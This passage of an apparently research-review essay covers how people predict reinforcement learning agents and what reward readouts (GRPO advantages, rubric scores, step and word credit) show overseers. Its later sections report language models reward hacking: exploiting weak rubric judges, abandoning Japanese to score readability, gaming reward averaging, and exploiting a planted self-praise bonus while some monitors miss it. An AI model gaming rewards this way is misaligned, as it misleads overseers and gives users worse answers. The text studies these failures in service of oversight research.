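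The online participants saw clips from early, middle and late in training. After each, they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, then described its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Their estimates followed the robots' actual progress. They noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the arm later overtook it.

Many of the descriptions also matched how the algorithms learn. Participants said that the robots moved at random early on, learned by trial and error or from rewards and penalties, and repeated moves that had worked. Only eight of the 1,105 statements mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning, but a description can be accurate without those terms.

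In other descriptions, people attributed goals and abilities to the agent that it didn't have. One interviewee thought it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward didn't include safety. Another thought it was considering whether to try the third row. In the online study, someone said the robot had divided the room into quadrants. This kind of Q-learning agent has only a table of values, with no map or record of particular falls.

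One of these mistakes concerns credit. An interviewee said the agent remembered moving from one tile to another and finding a lake there. Someone who believes this might expect the agent to repeat a whole successful route next time, as people did in the eligibility-trace experiment, but a Q-learning agent would have learned only about the last step.

The questions may have encouraged such answers. The interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's brain, and the online questionnaire asked what goals and knowledge the robot had. Neither study asked people to predict the agent's next move, so we don't know whether their ideas would have led to wrong predictions. In Popowski's experiment, some people predicted algorithms well despite a mostly wrong understanding of them. Similarly, "it wants to be safe" may be good enough for predicting a trained agent that avoids holes.

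### The case for an accurate readout alone

An overseer may not need to care how the agent learned. If a car never changes lanes, the bar for lane changes in an accurate readout is zero, whether the car learned this from one reward or a million. If so, people with an accurate readout should predict the behavior of a human-like learner and an ordinary one equally well.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compared ways for a program to forecast what an agent would do, and found that the internal plans of agents that explicitly plan ahead were particularly useful. A person might not get as much out of these plans as a program can. The preference experiments provide some evidence that people can use information from inside an agent, since reward bars helped participants judge the priorities of agents whose learning rule is very different from a person's.

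The argument is weaker when the overseer has to extrapolate. In the strategy game, people had to apply what they had learned to a new map, and reward bars did not consistently help them. Credit can also be assigned in more than one way, so calling a readout of credit accurate requires specifying what it is accurate about.

### The case for likeness

Nguyen and colleagues expect people to predict instance-based agents better than other kinds, though they leave this for future research. The idea is that people can use themselves as a model of a learner. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) draws on psychological research to argue that people interpret opaque technology through their own experience. If an agent learned as people do, this habit would help them predict it, even in situations that no readout covers. People should then predict a human-like learner better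 than other learners when they have no readout, and keep some of that advantage when they have one.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, provide some of the best evidence that people use themselves as a guide when predicting an AI's choices. They asked 300 people to make decisions about money, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet or give away, and then to predict the average choices of the language model GPT-4o. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants and were substantially more accurate. Both groups' predictions leaned towards their own choices to a similar degree, so this habit seems to have worked better for predicting people.

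We can't learn much about credit assignment from this, because GPT-4o differs from people in many other ways and the participants had spent their lives predicting people. A person's own choice is also usually a fair guess at the average person's choice.

How closely a model's learning resembles human learning may also matter less once training is over. In the last ten rounds of simple grids, people set off in a straight line at least 92% of the time, compared with 95% for Q-learning and only 52% for the equal-credit model. Someone who watched just these rounds would probably find Q-learning more human than the equal-credit model.

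A model can score well without choosing as people do. *S1CogBench* (2026) tests language models on psychological tasks. In one task, Qwen earned more reward than any other open model but predicted human choices worse than a baseline that treats every option as equally likely.

Making a system communicate like a person is easier than making it learn like one, and it may help a little. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a communication game with GPT-5. Prompting GPT-5 to write short, human-like descriptions made the exchanges slightly more accurate (p = .04), though people still rated human partners more highly. The prompt changed how GPT-5 wrote, and short comparisons may be easier to understand whether a person or a model writes them.

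### The case against familiar words

If people already treat agents as human, familiar words could strengthen that tendency. A bar labelled "safety" may suggest that the agent understands danger, when the bar represents one penalty in a reward function. Human-sounding labels should then lower people's accuracy wherever the agent doesn't reason like a human.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, came close to testing this. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 66% of the maths problems in both an easy set and a hard set. People got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right, so the best plan was to give ChatGPT only the hard set. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, saw each result, and then made a final choice for each set. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the other 58, it was presented as a neutral "black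 box".

| | Human-like presentation | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both sets to the AI | 34% | 15% |
| Made the best choice | 55% | 73% |

Both differences were significant (p = .016 and p = .046). The AI performed the same in both groups, so the presentation must have affected what people learned from it. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people who saw the AI succeed on hard problems assumed it was good at easy ones too, as they would with a person. But the experiment measured delegation and changed several features of the presentation at once, so nobody knows whether a single word on a chart would have a similar effect.

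Experience may not correct this habit. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used such systems more were better at predicting GPT-4o. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

He and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show how making an AI more human-like can harm its users. Suppose a user expects the AI's choices to differ from human choices by only half as much as they do, and the loss from any error is its square. The user loses 1 on average by deciding without information, and about as much by looking into the problem. If the AI's choices are off by 2.1, the user expects a loss of 1.10 and doesn't delegate. If its developers reduce the error to 1.9, the user expects a loss of 0.90, delegates, and actually loses 3.61. An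 agent that learns partly as people do could cause the same harm by seeming familiar enough that people stop checking it.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that would distinguish between these views. It would need one agent that assigns credit as people do and another that uses an ordinary method such as Q-learning. All participants would predict the agents' next moves, but only some would see a readout.

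Several studies come close to comparing how well people predict human-like learners and ordinary ones. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people predicted the next action of agents in the game *StarCraft II* after seeing one of two kinds of explanation or none, but the experiment didn't compare the two kinds of learner. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched 20 steps of another person's behaviour and predicted the next five. A separate study asked for predictions about scripted agents, which don't learn. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) asked 241 people to rate how predictable their AI teammates were, but didn't measure how well people predicted them. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) notes that little empirical work has examined how an agent's predictability affects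 the people who work with it.

The practical obstacles are modest. *NiceWebRL* (2025) describes software that lets people and deep reinforcement learning agents do the same tasks, and the grid world already has human data and working models. The researchers would have to match the two learners on performance, because an agent that always takes the same route is easy to predict regardless of how it learned. They should show readouts only from earlier decisions, to avoid giving away the answer. Testing people during and after training, on old and new grids, would show whether human-likeness helps mainly when people have to extrapolate. Another group could see the same numbers with human-sounding labels instead of neutral ones.

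The human-like learner would be harder to find. The equal-credit model starts finding the best target about as quickly as people do, but it wanders, and people watching would soon notice that they would move differently. A fairer test would need a model that learns from a single success and penalizes detours, and the researchers would have to check it against human choices before asking anyone to predict its behavior.

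## Language models: what there is to expose

The agents in the experiments so far had value estimates that someone could split up and display. Developers train many language models without any.

### One number for a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, so reinforcement learning treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

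In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the algorithm compares them. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the first answer contains a mistake that the model later corrects, the mistake and the correction both get +1.

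*OPPO* (2026) explains that GRPO has no learned value baseline. Instead of using a critic, it estimates how well the model usually does on a question from the group's average reward. An overseer therefore has no forecast for the next token or for any alternative to it, and can't draw an RDX or a TRD chart. The training signal is no more detailed, since every token in an answer gets the same credit.

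According to *OPPO*, a token's credit should ideally be the change in expected reward when the model writes that token, as in RUDDER. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the change for the whole answer, rescaled. If all four answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, just as a robot that always takes the key gets no credit for taking it.

A developer who wants to show more has to look at how the reward was put together, or add something that divides it up.

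### Rubric scores

No simple program can check an answer to an open-ended question, such as a request for medical advice, so developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model judge whether the answer meets each one. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

The judge's verdicts helped train the model, and anyone can read them, but GRPO uses only the total reward. The verdicts show why an answer earned its reward, but they don't show which tokens deserve the credit or predict what the model will do next.

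Scores on individual criteria show what the total hides. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 4 points for advising the reader to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six background facts. An answer that includes all six facts but not the ambulance advice scores 0.6, while an answer with that advice and only one fact scores 0.5.

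This helps only if the verdicts are right. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and had three stronger models from different companies check the same answers. The table gives the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three models rejected.

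| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two in three new credits were wrong. The reward from that judge kept rising, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop. On a separate medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Someone reading the rubric scores would have seen steady progress on clearly named criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check, which tracks the fraction of criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects. Both checks need a second judge, which can also be wrong.

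A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or disclaimer. The rubric barely covered errors and padding, so its scores could hardly show them, just as the motorway charts had no bar for crashes.

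Mahmoud and colleagues got a better warning from a measure that is much harder to interpret. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, this gap correlated with the outside judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 training steps of when those scores peaked. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what went wrong.

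### When one reward drowns out the others

Developers often combine several rewards, such as accuracy, format and length. The usual approach is to add them up and apply GRPO to the sum. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that the reward with the largest spread then dominates. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is:

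(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the sum)

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 and readability has a standard deviation of 5. The sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Four answers are enough to show the effect:

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage, summed first | Part from accuracy | Part from readability | Advantage, normalised separately |
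|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, readable | 1 | 5 | +1.18 | +0.20 | +0.98 | +2 |
| Accurate, hard to read | 1 | −5 | −0.78 | +0.20 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Inaccurate, readable | −1 | 5 | +0.78 | −0.20 | +0.98 | 0 |
| Inaccurate, hard to read | −1 | −5 | −1.18 | −0.20 | −0.98 | −2 |

With summing first, training strengthens the readable but inaccurate answer and weakens the accurate one that is hard to read.

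The two "part" columns add up exactly to the advantage. Each part is the component's reward minus its group mean, divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. A developer who logs the components can calculate these parts for any GRPO run, and they describe the real training signal. They still apply to the whole answer, but they would immediately show that accuracy contributes very little to the advantage.

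Ichihara and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. With ordinary GRPO, the model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one case, it rewrote an English sentence in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability. The sum of the two rewards rose, so only the separate scores would have shown the problem.

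Their remedy is to normalise each reward within the group and then add the results, as in the last column of the table. Each reward then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. The Llama model trained this way scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model judge preferred it to the original model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

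Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same step, normalising each reward separately before summing, and then rescale the advantages across the whole training batch. They point out that summing first also loses information. Suppose one of two answers passes two tests and the other passes neither. Summing first gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the better answer had passed only one test. Normalising separately and then summing gives +2 and −2. (The paper's own figures are smaller because it uses the sample standard deviation.) *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that summing first can turn different mixes of rewards into the same advantage.

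Normalising each reward separately can also lose information. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. That is true for each reward on its own, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the model learns nothing from the group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that this kind of normalisation still weights the rewards implicitly and leaves conflicts between them unresolved.

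Separate normalisation seems to help in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in under 4,000 tokens. It got 29.4% of AIME competition problems right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, compared with 29.8% for the original model. The benefit of the training on these problems was shorter answers, as the share of answers over the token limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO.

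Their experiments also show that an overseer can't infer a model's priorities from the weights in its reward function. For a larger model, cutting the weight on the length reward to three-quarters or a half changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The length reward was the easier one to earn, and the model still learned to earn it at the lower weights. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. With GDPO, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

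### One reward or seven

*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (September 2026) directly compares single and decomposed rewards. The model turns a player's query into a search plan, with fields such as the type of search, a cleaned-up query and extra queries to widen the results. Seven rewards score the format, the final results and the individual fields. The table shows results for the larger of the team's two models. The ranking score measures how high the games players wanted appear in the first 20 results, and its maximum is 100.

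| Training | Reward for search results | Average of all rewards | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.701 | 0.836 | 45.2 |
| Search results and format only | 0.732 | 0.820 | 50.6 |
| All seven rewards | 0.715 | 0.861 | 54.1 |

The team concludes that a single reward can't show which field caused a good or bad result, whereas separate rewards give training a signal for each field. The second claim is too strong, because the algorithm averaged the seven rewards into one number before training, so the model never got separate credit for each field. The seven rewards also contain more information than the search reward, because a language model judged each field individually, and the improvement may come from that information rather than from better credit assignment. Comparing training on seven separately normalised rewards with training on their plain average,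 with everything else the same, would isolate the effect of separate credit.

The main comparison used a method that learns from a fixed set of ranked answers. When the team tried GRPO with all seven rewards, the model exploited how the rewards were averaged. The average leaves out any reward that doesn't apply, so the model wrote fewer extra queries, which tended to score poorly, and more often declared that no search was needed. At the successful model's average scores, leaving out the reward for extra queries would raise the overall average from about 0.85 to 0.89. GDPO stopped this behaviour, but the ranking of games got substantially worse.

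A chart of each component's average score could easily miss this loophole. If the model writes extra queries only when they are likely to score well, their average score goes up. To reveal the loophole, the chart would also have to show how often each reward applied.

### Credit for steps, words and turns

A process reward model scores each step of a model's reasoning. Developers can train one on steps that people have marked, which *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as effective but expensive. The scores are part of the training signal if they feed into the reward, but they are a later reconstruction if a developer runs the scorer over finished transcripts.

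In either case, a high score may mean only that the step looks correct, and a correct step can be irrelevant to the answer. Zhang's survey therefore separates plausibility from causal contribution. A scorer that estimates the chance of a correct final answer is more informative, because the change in its score from one step to the next estimates the ideal credit that *OPPO* describes.

Raw step scores can also mislead an overseer, because scores that look too small to matter can have a large effect on training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents that get a small extra reward at each step. The software pools the steps from every run in a group, about 200 steps in all, and normalises the rewards across the pool. If one step earns a bonus of 0.01 and the other 199 earn nothing, that step's advantage is about 14. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantage,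 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. The paper reports measured advantages of about 5 to 9, both positive and negative, from rewards this small.

Other methods divide the final reward among the words of an answer. Attention-based credit uses the attention weights of the reward model, the network that scores the answer. This takes little computation, but Cao and colleagues object that attention weights can't be negative, so a word that spoils an answer can't get any blame. Their method, SCAR, uses Shapley values for pieces of the text. The reward model scores the answer with different pieces blanked out, and SCAR credits each piece with its average contribution to the score.

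For example, suppose the reward model scores "not" at 0, "bad" at −1 and "not bad" at 0.5. The share for "not" is the average of 0 and 1.5, or 0.75. The share for "bad" is the average of −1 and 0.5, or −0.25. Leaving out "bad" would lower the score from 0.5 to 0, but a reader could easily conclude from its negative share that the model should have left it out.

SCAR gives the model each share as a reward when it finishes that piece of text. At one setting, the shares replace the final reward, so an overseer could read, phrase by phrase, the rewards that trained the model. Cao and colleagues report that on sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following, models trained with SCAR learned faster and reached higher final rewards than those trained ordinarily or with attention-based credit. Like RUDDER's game scores, these results show that the credits helped training but do not establish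 that they were right.

*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) argues that Shapley values don't suit the parts of a single answer, because changing the order of the words usually changes the meaning. SCAR keeps the words in their original order, which avoids part of the problem. But the reward model still has to score text with gaps, which may not have appeared in its training data. Cao and colleagues say that having the language model fill the gaps would be better, and that they use blanks as a practical approximation.

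Blanking out a line also leaves everything after it unchanged. If a language model begins a solution with "let x be the width", the rest depends on that choice. Blanking out that line shows how the reward model scores an incomplete solution, not what the language model would have written if it had started differently.

Resampling tests this directly. A developer goes back to a point in the text, lets the model continue several times from each of two choices, and compares the average rewards. This is the same test as returning the robot to step 0. The drawback is how much text the model must generate. For a record of 100,000 tokens, ten new continuations from every token would take about 50 billion tokens. Testing only 50 evenly spaced turns (complete responses or tool calls) would take about 25 million. Zhang lists two training methods, C3 and CCPO, that assign credit to whole turns by leaving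 out one at a time. When a method like this supplies the training signal, its credits record what the model learned from, whereas resampling after training shows how the finished model behaves.

### Splitting a reward model by person

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and people disagree. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split the learned reward into a shared part and a part for each person. In principle, an overseer could then see whose values the reward model reflects.

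The personal parts gave no reliable benefit when the model was fitted to two collections of real preferences. In one collection, setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy in predicting new choices by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. The shared part alone beat the original reward model by about 3 points.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In an artificial population with planted disagreements, a person's own reward predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. Planting opposing preferences in one of the real collections raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model represents differently. Even so, a company that displayed these personal profiles would have no good evidence that they meant anything.

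The study also found that its labels can be unreliable. To label the shared part, the team compared it with concepts such as "confidence" and "repetition", each defined by contrasting examples that a language model wrote. They then had another language model write examples for six of the concepts from the same prompts. The average agreement between the two versions of a concept was 0.67, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (complete agreement). For "repetition" it was −0.25, so a bar with that label could point up or down depending on which model wrote the examples.

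This decomposition is a reconstruction, fitted to the internal features of an existing reward model. The team didn't use it to train a language model.

### Tests with overseers

The closest thing to a test of oversight used automated overseers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) secretly added a bonus to a judge's score for answers with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, a small language model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. Automated monitors then had to work out from the training logs when the exploitation began.

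Two monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs. Only one of them could see the total score, so seeing it didn't help. An agent that compared early answers with late ones and ran its own analyses detected all six, and its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps.

None of the monitors saw the reward split into its parts. The researchers hid the split because they had used it to date the start of the exploitation, so showing it would have revealed much of the answer. In ordinary training, the bias is mixed into the judge's verdicts and nobody has a clean score to compare them with. Five of the authors also checked whether the exploitation was visible around those dates, but they did so to validate the dates rather than to test a readout.

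No known experiment has asked people to use rubric scores, step scores or word-level credit to predict a language model's behaviour or to catch it exploiting its reward. Wang and colleagues' setup could support one. Some participants would see only the answers, some would also see the total score, and others would see the verdict on each criterion. All would judge when the exploitation began and predict how the model would respond to a new prompt. If the judge is weak, the verdicts might well make people worse at both tasks, because they would take a rising score for "gives correct dosage" as a sign of improvement.
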